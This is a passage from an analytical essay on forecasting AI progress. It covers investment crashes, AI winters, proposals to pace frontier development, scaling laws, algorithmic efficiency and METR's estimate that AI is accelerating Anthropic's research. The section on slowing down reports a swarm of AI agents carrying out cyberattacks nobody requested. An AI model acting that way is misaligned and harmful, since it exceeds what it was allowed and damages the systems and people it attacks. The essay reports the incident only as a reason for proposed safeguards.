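AI has some of the same protection. Suppose buyers add 1 unit of computing power in the first year, 2.5 in the second and 6.25 in the third, for a total of 9.75. If sales halve in the fourth year, buyers still add about 3.1 units, and the total grows by about a third. It would have grown 2.6-fold if the boom had continued. Researchers would have more chips after the crash than before it, and possibly cheaper ones, since bankrupt companies sell their equipment at a discount.

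However, this protection doesn't last as long as it did for railways. Trains can still run through a cutting dug in 1847, while Alphabet expects its servers to last six years. The buildings and power connections would remain useful for decades, but after a crash lasting five or six years, somebody would have to buy new chips.

A crash would also hurt some developers much more than others. OpenAI and Anthropic rely on outside investors, while Alphabet has a search business that made money long before language models and presumably would continue to. Frontier research could continue at two or three rich companies while the rest merged or closed. With fewer rivals, those companies would be under less pressure to release better models every few months.

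The two "AI winters", periods when funding for the field fell sharply, had a different cause. By the early 1970s, researchers had promised far more than they had delivered. The British mathematician James Lighthill concluded in *Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey* (1973) that methods that worked on toy problems failed on real ones because the number of possibilities to search grew explosively. The British government then ended most of its support for AI research, and American military funders became stricter.

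The second winter began in the late 1980s. Companies had spent heavily on expert systems, programs that followed rules written down by human specialists. The systems were expensive to maintain and failed on cases the rules didn't cover. The market for the special computers that ran them collapsed in 1987, when ordinary workstations became good enough.

Railways and fibre worked, but investors paid too much for them. In the AI winters, the technology disappointed first and funders cut their spending afterwards. If AI spending falls sharply, forecasters will need to know which of these has happened. If models are still improving and customers still want them, the crash is mostly bad news for shareholders, but if spending fell because models stopped improving, the crash is direct evidence of a plateau.

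Research continued through the AI winters, and several of the main ingredients of today's systems come from years when AI was deeply unfashionable. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams published their paper on backpropagation, the method that still trains neural networks, in 1986. By the end of the decade, Yann LeCun was using it to read handwritten digits, and Christopher Watkins had invented Q-learning, a method of reinforcement learning. Nobody can say how much sooner today's systems would have arrived if funders had been more patient.

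In 1989, one clever person with a workstation could work out a good idea about neural networks. Testing an idea at the frontier now can take thousands of chips, so a modern AI winter might stop a larger share of the useful work than earlier ones did.

### Whether cheap models eat the profits

Profits could also shrink even if the technology keeps improving. Some developers publish their models' parameters, and anyone with enough chips can run these "open-weight" models without paying the developer. If an open model is nearly as good as the best closed one, the closed model's owner can't charge much more than it costs to run, which leaves little money for research.

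Whether a laboratory profits from a model depends on how long its lead lasts. Suppose it spends $10 billion to develop a model that earns $2 billion a month until an equally good open model appears, and nothing afterwards. A seven-month lead brings in $14 billion, a profit of $4 billion, while a three-month lead brings in $6 billion, a loss of $4 billion. So a laboratory can go broke while improving its models as fast as ever if competitors catch up sooner.

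The gap between open-weight models and the frontier doesn't seem to be closing. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* finds that the best open-weight reasoning models have gained 13.3 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, compared with an Epoch AI estimate of 16.6 for the frontier as a whole. Epoch AI's figure of 14 points a year, cited in the first section, would make the two rates almost equal. Good open models had been available for well over a year when OpenAI and Anthropic reached their $100 billion in revenue, so plenty of customers evidently pay for the best model or for the products around it.

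It is harder to know whether customers will keep paying. Once an open model can do a company's routine work, a better model is worth paying for only if the company also has harder work to give it. Demand for frontier models therefore depends on companies finding new uses for them as the old ones become cheap.

Open models threaten the laboratories much more than the owners of data centres. Amazon can rent out its chips to run anybody's model, and it may rent out more chips if cheap models encourage people to use more AI. Capital expenditure could therefore keep rising while the money for frontier research shrinks. That research would probably continue, but companies that own data centres might pay for it themselves, as Alphabet and Meta already do, because better models attract customers for their chips.

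### Slowing down on purpose

So far we have assumed that developers want to go as fast as they can afford. But in September 2026 one of the most prominent of them, Amodei (2026), wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." Leaders of other large AI companies soon supported the call, as Gibson (2026) reported in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*.

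Amodei gave two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. And a swarm of AI agents had carried out cyberattacks nobody had asked for, in an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The damage was small, but he feared that a more capable swarm could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage within six to twelve months.

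Under his proposal, training and research would continue, and "progress will still seem fast", but companies would take enough time to make each model safe and let outsiders confirm it. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. As a first step, each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have. Anthropic has committed to this regardless of what its rivals do. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Their governments would then seek an agreement with authoritarian governments.

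The order of the steps makes sense given the prisoner's dilemma between rival laboratories. Verification comes first because an agreement does little good if nobody can see who is breaking it. Amodei also accepts that some forms of coordination would be legally difficult without the government's help. An agreement among American companies would not reassure anyone who fears being overtaken by China, so he needs the third step. He expects some of the steps to be much harder than others.

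On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of several companies signed an accord at the White House. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk among the signatories. Each company promised strong internal controls, an independent external auditor and a board committee to read the auditor's reports. The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding".

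None of these promises limits how fast anyone may develop AI. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." A forecaster should not count the accord as a slowdown, although audits might later help verify one.

The most specific proposal for a limit came from OpenAI in November. Pachocki suggested that developers agree on a level of pretraining loss, together with other measurements, that none of them would cross until they had reached a safety milestone, such as finding a replacement for today's monitoring of models' written reasoning. They would then agree on the next limit. He expects a loss of roughly 0.68 to 0.70 on OpenAI's scale to bring further transformative abilities, but says he doesn't know what they will be.

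Companies would first have to measure loss in the same way. Davidmanheim objects in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026) that Anthropic cuts text into more fragments per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per fragment. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 700. If one developer cuts the passage into 1,000 fragments and the other into 1,250, they report losses of 0.70 and 0.56 per fragment. They could fix this fairly easily by dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead.

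Gains from later training are harder to deal with because a limit on pretraining loss doesn't affect them. Ivanov tried to estimate how much progress would continue despite the limit. He fitted an equation to 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, predicting each model's capability score from its pretraining loss and release date. Among models with equal loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, which is 52% of the 13.3-point annual trend for open models, with a margin of error from 35% to 75%.

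If the same is true at the frontier, a cap on loss would at most halve the speed of progress. A milestone that was three years away when the cap took effect would be almost six years away, with a margin of error from four to nearly nine years. Ivanov isn't sure that the result carries over, and it might overstate how much a cap would slow progress, because laboratories that couldn't spend money on lowering loss would spend more on reinforcement learning, and progress there would probably speed up. He also notes that a company could cheat by making its loss artificially high, since a model that never writes the letter Z has an infinite loss but could still be very capable.

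Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December by publishing his own company's losses. He is keen to develop shared measures but thinks loss alone would be a flawed basis for a limit. By early December the two companies agreed that some common limit would be useful, but they hadn't agreed on what to measure or where to set the limit.

Another option is to limit what companies do with their chips. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives an example in which a company cuts the share of its compute that goes to capabilities research from 66% to 20%, and 51% goes to serving customers. Each company would log every job that runs on its chips and publish the totals. Dean and Larsen admit that simple logs would be too easy to falsify, but argue that stronger audits could keep the error to about 6%.

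This plan has commercial appeal because companies could keep selling AI and buying chips. It would also break the link between spending and progress that many forecasts rely on, since capital expenditure could double while capabilities research shrank.

A fixed share wouldn't limit research compute for long, though. Lowering the share from 66% to 20% cuts research compute by a factor of 3.3. If the company's total compute grows 2.5-fold a year, like the supply of new chips, research compute returns to its original level in about 16 months. The permitted share would have to keep falling to have a lasting effect.

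Some slowing may already have happened. OpenAI says it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security, which somewhat weakened its competitive position, according to ai-today.org's *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. These statements are stronger evidence than the White House accord, because a company that pauses alone loses ground to its rivals. But OpenAI also uses that loss to argue for common rules. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* had predicted in October that the company would find it hard to get every frontier developer to agree.

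A lasting, verified slowdown still looks less likely than not over the next year or two. The companies have strong reasons to break an agreement, they disagree about the measure, and no agreement yet includes China. But the chance is far from negligible, because the people who would have to slow down are proposing it themselves. Another serious incident could change their minds, or their governments', within weeks.

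A forecast therefore has to specify whether it allows for the possibility that developers slow down. Suppose a forecaster gives an AI milestone a 60% chance of arriving by 2029 if nobody slows down and a 20% chance if developers do, and thinks there is a 30% chance that they will. The overall forecast is 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 20% = 48%. Another forecaster who publishes the 60% figure may hold the same views about the technology. If 2029 passes without the milestone because of a treaty, that outcome is evidence about the first forecaster's judgment of both politics and technology, but it doesn't test the 60% forecast, which assumed no slowdown.

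The AI Futures Project says its 2027 dates assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development much, and Fitzgerald expects a trillion dollars of spending in 2027 only "barring some serious 'pacing'" of the market. Extending a trend line involves a similar assumption, because no agreement was holding back progress during the years the line was fitted to. Forecasts can also affect whether the assumption holds. Amodei called for a slowdown partly because he expected progress to be so fast without one.

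## How much capability does further investment buy?

If developers keep adding compute, researchers can estimate fairly well how much better the next model will be at predicting text, but they are much worse at estimating what it will be able to do. It is also hard to tell how much past progress came from compute and how much from better methods, and forecasters need to know this to judge what would happen if spending stopped growing.

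### Loss and compute

The usual scaling law for compute is:

L(C) = L<sub>∞</sub> + A × C<sup>−α</sup>

L is the pretraining loss and C is the training compute. L<sub>∞</sub> is a floor, the loss that would remain even with unlimited compute because text is partly unpredictable. For example, nobody can know for certain what name a novelist will give the next character. The rest of the loss, called the reducible loss, shrinks as compute grows, and the exponent α determines how quickly.

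Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion and found that loss falls as compute grows, with an exponent of 0.050. (Jared Kaplan and his co-author Dario Amodei now work at Anthropic.) Since 10<sup>−0.05</sup> is about 0.89, each tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss by about 11%. Halving the loss takes 2<sup>20</sup>, or about a million, times the compute.

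Their formula had no floor, so the 11% applied to the whole loss. With a floor, the same exponent cuts only the part of the loss above the floor by 11%, but the best-fitting exponent is usually larger. In *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026), one set of training runs gives an exponent of 0.044 without a floor and 0.065 with a floor of about 0.99. According to *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026), leaving out the floor can easily make the exponent look less than half its true size.

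The choice hardly matters over a short range but matters a lot over a long one. The table applies those two fits to a model with a starting loss of 3.

| Compute multiplied by | Loss without a floor (α = 0.044) | Loss with a floor of 0.99 (α = 0.065) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.71 | 2.72 |
| 100 | 2.45 | 2.48 |
| 10,000 | 2.00 | 2.09 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.63 | 1.81 |

A laboratory can use either formula to plan its next model, but not to predict where progress ends, because the first curve eventually falls to zero and the second never goes below 0.99.

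The exponent may also change as runs get larger. In the same momentum paper, two exponents, about 0.115 for small runs and 0.032 for large ones, fit the results better than one. At 0.032, ten times the compute cuts the loss by only 7%. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, therefore describes the scaling law as a local empirical model rather than a universal theorem.

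### Why small drops in loss can matter

Spending ten times as much to cut the loss by 11% may be a better deal than it sounds, because the loss is an average over every fragment of text, and most fragments are easy. Any decent model can close a bracket or finish a common phrase.

Suppose 99 of every 100 fragments of a program are routine, and predicting the hundredth requires understanding what the program does. If a better model raises the probability it assigns to the correct hundredth fragment from 1% to 90%, its loss on that fragment falls by ln 90, or about 4.5. The average loss over all 100 fragments falls by only 0.045, even though the model has gone from nearly always missing the hard fragment to nearly always getting it right.

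Small differences also compound over long tasks, as in LeCun's calculation. If a model can't correct its mistakes, raising its success rate per step from 98% to 99% increases its chance of finishing a 100-step task from 13% to 37%.

However, a model could also lower its loss by 0.045 by getting slightly better at guessing variable names in code, which would be of little use. Researchers therefore have to run experiments to find out how useful a model with a given loss is. Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky's comment that "Not one soul upon the Earth predicted which capabilities would fall where" on OpenAI's scale.

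The closest we have to a formula for converting loss into capability is an equation that Ivanov fitted to open-weight models. It accounts for 90% of the variation in their capability scores, but Ivanov fitted it after the models were released, and about half of the yearly improvement came from something other than loss. A laboratory that knows its next model's loss still can't use that loss to work out which jobs the model will be able to do.

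### The break in OpenAI's losses

Cotra and Denain's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's published losses, leaving out an unreleased internal model. The lines meet in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before that date and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, or 7.1 times as fast. The Swedish technology site Techkoll reports that METR, where Cotra and Denain work, has since given a range of four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend (*METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*, 2026).

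A scaling law doesn't predict a break like this if a developer's compute and efficiency each grow by a constant factor every year. The reducible loss then shrinks by the same percentage every year, so each drop is slightly smaller than the last.

We can use the 2020 exponent to estimate roughly what each rate of improvement would require. It helps to combine compute and efficiency into one number, effective compute, which is the compute a developer would need to get the same result with its old methods. For a model with a loss of 0.9 and no floor:

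| Fall in loss over a year | Required growth in effective compute |
|---|---|
| 0.022 | 1.6-fold |
| 0.105 | 12-fold |
| 0.156 | 45-fold |

A laboratory that quadruples its compute and triples its efficiency in a year increases its effective compute 12-fold, as in the middle row. These numbers are very rough, because the exponent comes from small models tested on web text, whereas OpenAI tested its models on its own code. Still, the slow years seem at least as odd as the fast one, because between 2022 and 2025 OpenAI's loss fell as if its effective compute had barely grown, while the field's compute was growing rapidly.

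### Backlog, new methods or AI help?

One explanation is that OpenAI was catching up. The LessWrong user gw (2026) calls this "the null hypothesis to beat" in *gw's Shortform* and thinks METR should have included it in its report. OpenAI had reportedly failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Greg Brockman, its president, then described a model from around March 2026, codenamed Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, the company fixed its pretraining problems, applied the improvements it had accumulated, and used much more compute than in its previous runs.

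The arithmetic makes this plausible. Two years of 12-fold growth would have multiplied effective compute by 144, but two years at OpenAI's slow pace multiplied it by less than 3. That leaves a backlog of about a factor of 50. To reach the recent pace of 45-fold a year, OpenAI would need its ordinary 12-fold growth and a further factor of about 4 a year from the backlog. If this is right, the loss should eventually go back to falling more slowly. But the backlog could last up to three years at this rate, so the fast period may not be nearly over.

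Another possibility is that researchers found much better ways to pretrain models. A new method could also look like a one-off jump, but other laboratories would probably copy it or find it themselves, and it might lead to more discoveries. This explanation overlaps with the backlog one, since much of the backlog was new methods. The two differ on whether OpenAI's researchers recently became faster at finding improvements or only recently used ones they had already found.

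If AI systems made the researchers faster, the trend could keep getting steeper as the systems improve. AI help probably didn't start the break, though. gw cites outside estimates that the largest training runs take three or four months, so a model released in March 2026 would have begun training in 2025, using even earlier research, from when AI helped much less. AI could have contributed more to models released later in 2026. Pachocki wrote in November that AI might bring an avalanche of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, which suggests he doesn't think it has happened yet.

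Some of the break could come from how OpenAI measured its losses. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the figures may not correct for a change in how OpenAI split text into fragments between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new method produces 10% fewer fragments, that alone could raise the loss per fragment from 0.81 to 0.90, an increase as large as four years of progress at the old pace. Without a correction, the slow years would look slower than they were, and the later speed-up would look bigger by comparison. But the change happened in 2024, so it couldn't have produced a drop in 2026.

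Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who writes about AI trends, worries that the shape of the graph is an artefact, because recent models have trained more on code, which would help them on a test made of code. Ivanov's results reduce this concern, at least for open models, because he got nearly the same answer whether he measured loss on code, web pages or a mixture of other texts. The test set is also small, as OpenAI admits, so small differences between models are unreliable. But a fall this large is harder to attribute to chance, because every model was tested on the same text.

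Anthropic's losses, which Kaplan published on 4 December, provide a partial check. METR found that they also seemed to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. According to Techkoll, METR thinks part of the difference may come from the earlier years, when OpenAI's loss was fairly flat and Anthropic's kept falling.

This fits the backlog explanation well. A company that kept improving its pretraining had less to catch up on, so its loss curve should bend less. But OpenAI's catching up can't explain why Anthropic's curve bent at all. Most likely, OpenAI's sevenfold figure comes mostly from its backlog, and pretraining also sped up somewhat across the industry. New methods, more compute or AI help could each have caused the wider speed-up, and we can't tell which from the loss curves.

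### Why other measures show no break

If pretraining had suddenly started improving so much faster, capability scores should have risen faster too. Yet the Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's own index show no break in early 2026. On 5 December three METR researchers, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich, suggested a reason, which Techkoll summarises. Models differ in how well they predict text and in how much they gain from writing more before they answer. A model that makes better use of a long chain of reasoning can score much higher on benchmarks even if its pretraining loss hardly changes.

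Kaplan reports the same pattern at Anthropic, where large-scale reinforcement learning brought big gains on the Epoch index but barely changed the loss. So OpenAI's progress could have come mainly from teaching its models to reason at length in 2024 and 2025, and mainly from improving the underlying models in 2026. The loss would then show a sharp break even though overall improvement stayed steady.

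A company has a limited number of researchers and chips. If it moves them from reasoning to pretraining when pretraining offers more, progress in reasoning will tend to slow as progress in pretraining speeds up. Without that link, it would be a strange coincidence if one slowed just as the other sped up by enough to make up for it. METR presents its explanation as a hypothesis, and its notes get less review than its full reports.

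So neither curve alone is a good guide for a forecaster. The rise of reasoning models was not visible in OpenAI's losses. Someone who extends the 2026 losses may expect a leap in ability that doesn't come, unless the better pretrained models gain as much from reinforcement learning as the old ones did.

### How much comes from better methods?

Researchers measure algorithmic progress by the factor by which better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls this factor the compute efficiency gain. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 essay, lists yearly estimates of 2.8-fold from Epoch AI (compute requirements halving every eight months), about threefold for open models, and fourfold, which is Amodei's guess. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by Ho and colleagues, gives a higher estimate of about sixfold.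 This estimate is based on benchmark scores, so it can include improvements that don't appear in the pretraining loss.

These differences matter for the question of what drives progress. If training compute quadruples every year:

| Yearly efficiency gain | Yearly growth in effective compute | Share of the growth from better methods |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 12-fold | 44% |
| 6-fold | 24-fold | 56% |
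| 10-fold | 40-fold | 62% |

(The last column compares logarithms, because the two kinds of growth multiply.)

In 2024, researchers thought that growth in compute was contributing more to AI progress than better methods were. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) used the results of many past models to estimate how fast methods had improved overall, and found that the relative importance of better methods had declined. Tamay Besiroglu, who co-led the work, told MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, that methods had probably kept improving at a constant rate while compute grew faster.

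Kaplan now says that algorithmic progress has accounted for most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train. He adds that public estimates of their training compute have typically been too high.

That matters because outsiders usually calculate the efficiency gain from their estimate of the compute. If they think a company used 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations when it used 10<sup>26</sup>, they underestimate the efficiency of its methods by a factor of three. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI trained GPT-4, released in 2023, with about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. If so, a Claude model that led the field three years later used at most five times as much compute, whereas quadrupling every year would have meant 64 times as much.

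Compute still matters. Kaplan calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers need it to find and test better methods. A company could spend ten times as much on chips, use most of them for experiments, and end up with a better model that took no more compute to train. An outsider would call this algorithmic progress, even though it depended on the company buying more chips.

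### Better data or better models?

Better methods include better data. In a small-scale experiment by Patel and Han, better data reduced the compute needed 12.0-fold, compared with 3.7-fold for better training recipes.

The 2019 dataset, OpenWebText, contained about 9 billion fragments of text from pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for. By 2025, public datasets drew on the whole web, and their makers trained separate programs to recognise the pages that would improve a model most. Patel and Han found that the gains from better models and better data were mostly independent. Old models gained about as much from new data as new models did, so a developer could usually add the two gains together.

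They warn against concluding that work on model design was wasted. Much of it made larger training runs possible by stopping them from becoming unstable or running out of memory. This kind of improvement brings no benefit in an experiment where every run is small. A large model may also gain less from carefully selected training text, because it has room to learn from mediocre text too. They compare the old models to sailboats, which have to choose their cargo carefully, and the new ones to container ships.

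If the two savings multiply, they total about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year, well below the estimates of three- to sixfold. Patel and Han tested only public methods and only pretraining, which probably explains some of the gap. The size of the runs may explain more of it.

The split also affects the forecast. If most of the gains came from selecting better pages, those gains could run out, since the web has only so much good text. Synthetic text might replace it, but Patel and Han didn't test that. But they cite AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's point that data selection suits automated research. An AI could train small models on many selections and keep whichever selection worked best.

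### Improvements that need large training runs

Some improvements, which researchers call scale-dependent, hardly help a small model but save a lot of compute in a large one. If most improvements are like this, better methods can't fully replace spending, because developers need ever larger training runs to benefit from them.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) investigated the sources of past efficiency gains, which an earlier estimate had put at 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. They removed improvements one at a time from a small modern model and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same loss. Most improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together they reduced it by a factor of 7.9, less than the 21.7 obtained by multiplying the separate gains, because their effects partly overlapped.

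The researchers therefore looked for the missing gains at larger scales. Until 2017, most language models used a design called the LSTM, which reads a text one fragment at a time. The Transformer, which replaced it, can look back at all the earlier fragments at once. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach an easy target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extending the trend to the largest training runs of 2017 gives a factor of about 77.

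The gap grows because the Transformer has a larger exponent in its scaling law. For example, suppose two designs with exponents of 0.04 and 0.05 do equally well at some small amount of compute. When the better design gets *C* times that amount, the worse one needs *C*<sup>0.05/0.04</sup>, or *C*<sup>1.25</sup>, times that amount to match it. The worse design therefore needs *C*<sup>0.25</sup> times as much compute as the better one, which is 10 times as much when *C* is 10,000 and 100 times as much when *C* is 100 million.

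The other large gain came from correcting a mistake in the 2020 scaling laws. Kaplan and colleagues had advised developers to spend extra compute mostly on bigger models. By their formula, a developer with 100 times the compute should make its model about 29 times larger and use only 3.5 times as much data. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind found that model size and data should grow equally, by a factor of ten each in this case, and trained a model called Chinchilla this way. Later work traced the mistake partly to the small models used in the original experiments. The correction makes little difference to small models but matters more as models get larger.

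Gundlach and colleagues could account for a 3,360-fold gain by 2023. The switch to the Transformer contributed a factor of 352, and the Chinchilla correction contributed a factor of 3.7. Together, these two changes make up 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale.

This is good evidence that scale matters, but the exact numbers are uncertain. The largest Transformer in the study had 29 million parameters, so the figures for frontier models depend on a very long extrapolation. The researchers also assumed that developers followed the old advice before 2022 and the new advice afterwards, which they can't confirm for many models.

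Scale dependence can also make the rate of progress misleading. If nobody had discovered anything after the Transformer but compute had kept quadrupling every year, the Transformer's advantage in the example above would have grown by a factor of 4<sup>0.25</sup>, or 41%, a year. A researcher would have reported steady algorithmic progress if they compared each new model with an LSTM, but none if they compared it with the first Transformer.

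### What happens if compute stops growing?

This matters most for the idea that AI researchers could set off an intelligence explosion with a fixed stock of chips. Forecasters judge whether that could happen partly by how much research effort has improved efficiency in the past. If those gains came partly from growing training runs, the same effort would achieve less once the runs stopped growing.

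In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026), Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, agrees with the argument but thinks the effect is small. He points out that Gundlach and colleagues compared methods over a very wide range of compute, whereas a company probably compares this year's methods with last year's.

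He gives an example with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 10<sup>25</sup> operations in 2025 and another with 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> in 2026. With the old methods, it would have needed 10<sup>26</sup> operations to match the 2026 model, so it reports a 3.3-fold efficiency gain. To remove the effect of scale, it should instead train a model with the new methods and only 10<sup>25</sup> operations. If the old methods would need 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations to match that model, the gain is 2.5-fold, so the reported figure was too high, but most of the gain did not depend on scale.

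The two-exponent example leads to a similar conclusion. Tripling the compute widens the gap between the designs by a factor of only 1.3, compared with 10 when compute grows 10,000-fold. So scale dependence can explain most of the gains over a decade while distorting a one-year estimate only modestly.

However, Davidson is guessing how companies measure their progress, and he asks them to publish the figures that would settle the question. His correction is also about methods researchers have already found. If compute stayed fixed for years, researchers might run out of improvements that work at that scale, and they couldn't discover the ones that only appear in larger runs. Two weeks earlier, in *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) had acknowledged that progress might be much slower under those conditions.

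Anthropic's recent models are some evidence for his more optimistic view. If the company reached the frontier with fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, many of its improvements worked without a huge increase in training compute. But its researchers had a growing supply of chips for their experiments, so its success doesn't show how fast methods would improve if that supply stopped growing too.

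## Is AI already speeding up AI research?

A METR team spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October 2026, investigating whether AI was speeding up the company's research. The team did about as much work as two and a half full-time people. It interviewed around fifteen employees and studied internal figures on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. On 5 November it published the results in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

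METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This applies only to well-specified tasks, which have a clear right answer or test of success. METR is very uncertain about the number and would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

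### How fast is Anthropic's progress?

The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which includes models the company hasn't released. METR estimates that scores on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The confidence interval understates the uncertainty because it doesn't account for the choice of method. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

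The estimated acceleration also depends on where the new trend is assumed to begin. When Anthropic released a preview of Mythos, a new and larger family of models, in April 2026, it calculated how much steeper its trend had become. The slope had risen 1.9-fold if the new trend began with Claude Opus 4.5. If it began with Claude Opus 4.6, only ten weeks later, the slope had risen 4.3-fold, but that estimate was based on little more than one big jump.

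A one-time jump and a steeper slope imply different futures. If Mythos was better because it was bigger, Anthropic gained several months of progress once and may then have continued at its old pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could support this view. But the unreleased models kept improving after Mythos, and including them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph with both a jump at Mythos and a steeper slope, and found that this also fits well. In that version, the slope after Mythos is 1.63 times as steep as before.

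METR guesses that AI is responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. If so, Anthropic would still be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before without help from AI. METR thinks other factors influenced the start of the speed-up in late 2025, but it is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further over the next year.

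Readers can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress, forecasts and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster, which is plausible, since a description of how a company doubled its speed would be very useful to a competitor. But because of the redactions, the 80% is METR's judgment about data the public hasn't seen, and METR says that much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation.

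There were also smaller problems. Halfway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety. One member of the METR team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also depends on companies for future access, which could make it reluctant to criticise them, though it was blunt about the redactions.

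Anthropic had been more cautious in its August risk report, writing that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. METR also read a private version, in which Anthropic was less certain. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version's central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from one of the report's leading indicators that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97.

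The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters only because Anthropic set a safety threshold at 2. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, defines "dramatic acceleration" as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. The acceleration must also plausibly come from AI rather than from extra compute. In its filing to go public, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra thinks it already has. Like Anthropic, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) rates the catastrophic risk from the company's July models as low, but it finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

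The result surprised several people who follow the subject closely. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. Mowshowitz was not surprised, because OpenAI and Anthropic had been saying much the same for months.

### Did each company simply speed up once?

The writer nostalgebraist offers a simpler explanation for the break in Anthropic's trend in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread that began in 2024. When OpenAI introduced reasoning models in 2024, its scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index began to rise about twice as fast, and it pulled ahead of everyone else. Anthropic's scores showed no such break until late 2025, when their rate of increase also suddenly doubled, with a roughly straight trend before and after.

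OpenAI and Anthropic have each doubled their speed once. If AI help had produced a second acceleration on top of the one from reasoning models, the frontier should now be moving about four times as fast as it did originally. nostalgebraist therefore suggests that large-scale reinforcement learning may just have reached Anthropic a year later. Nobody attributed OpenAI's acceleration to AI doing research, because the AI agents of 2024 were not good enough to help much.

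Epoch AI finds a trend of 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 for models without reasoning training, which fits the first half of this account. An earlier Epoch AI analysis found that progress sped up by 90% from April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model. The difference between the two dates suggests that the change is hard to date precisely with so few models. If April is right, reasoning training can't fully explain the acceleration, even in 2024.

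*Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*, a more careful test that Epoch AI published in April 2026, fitted eight kinds of curve to each of four measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML, which tests models on unusual machine-learning problems. It fitted each curve to only the earlier data, checked how well the curve predicted scores over the next six months, then added another observation and repeated the process.

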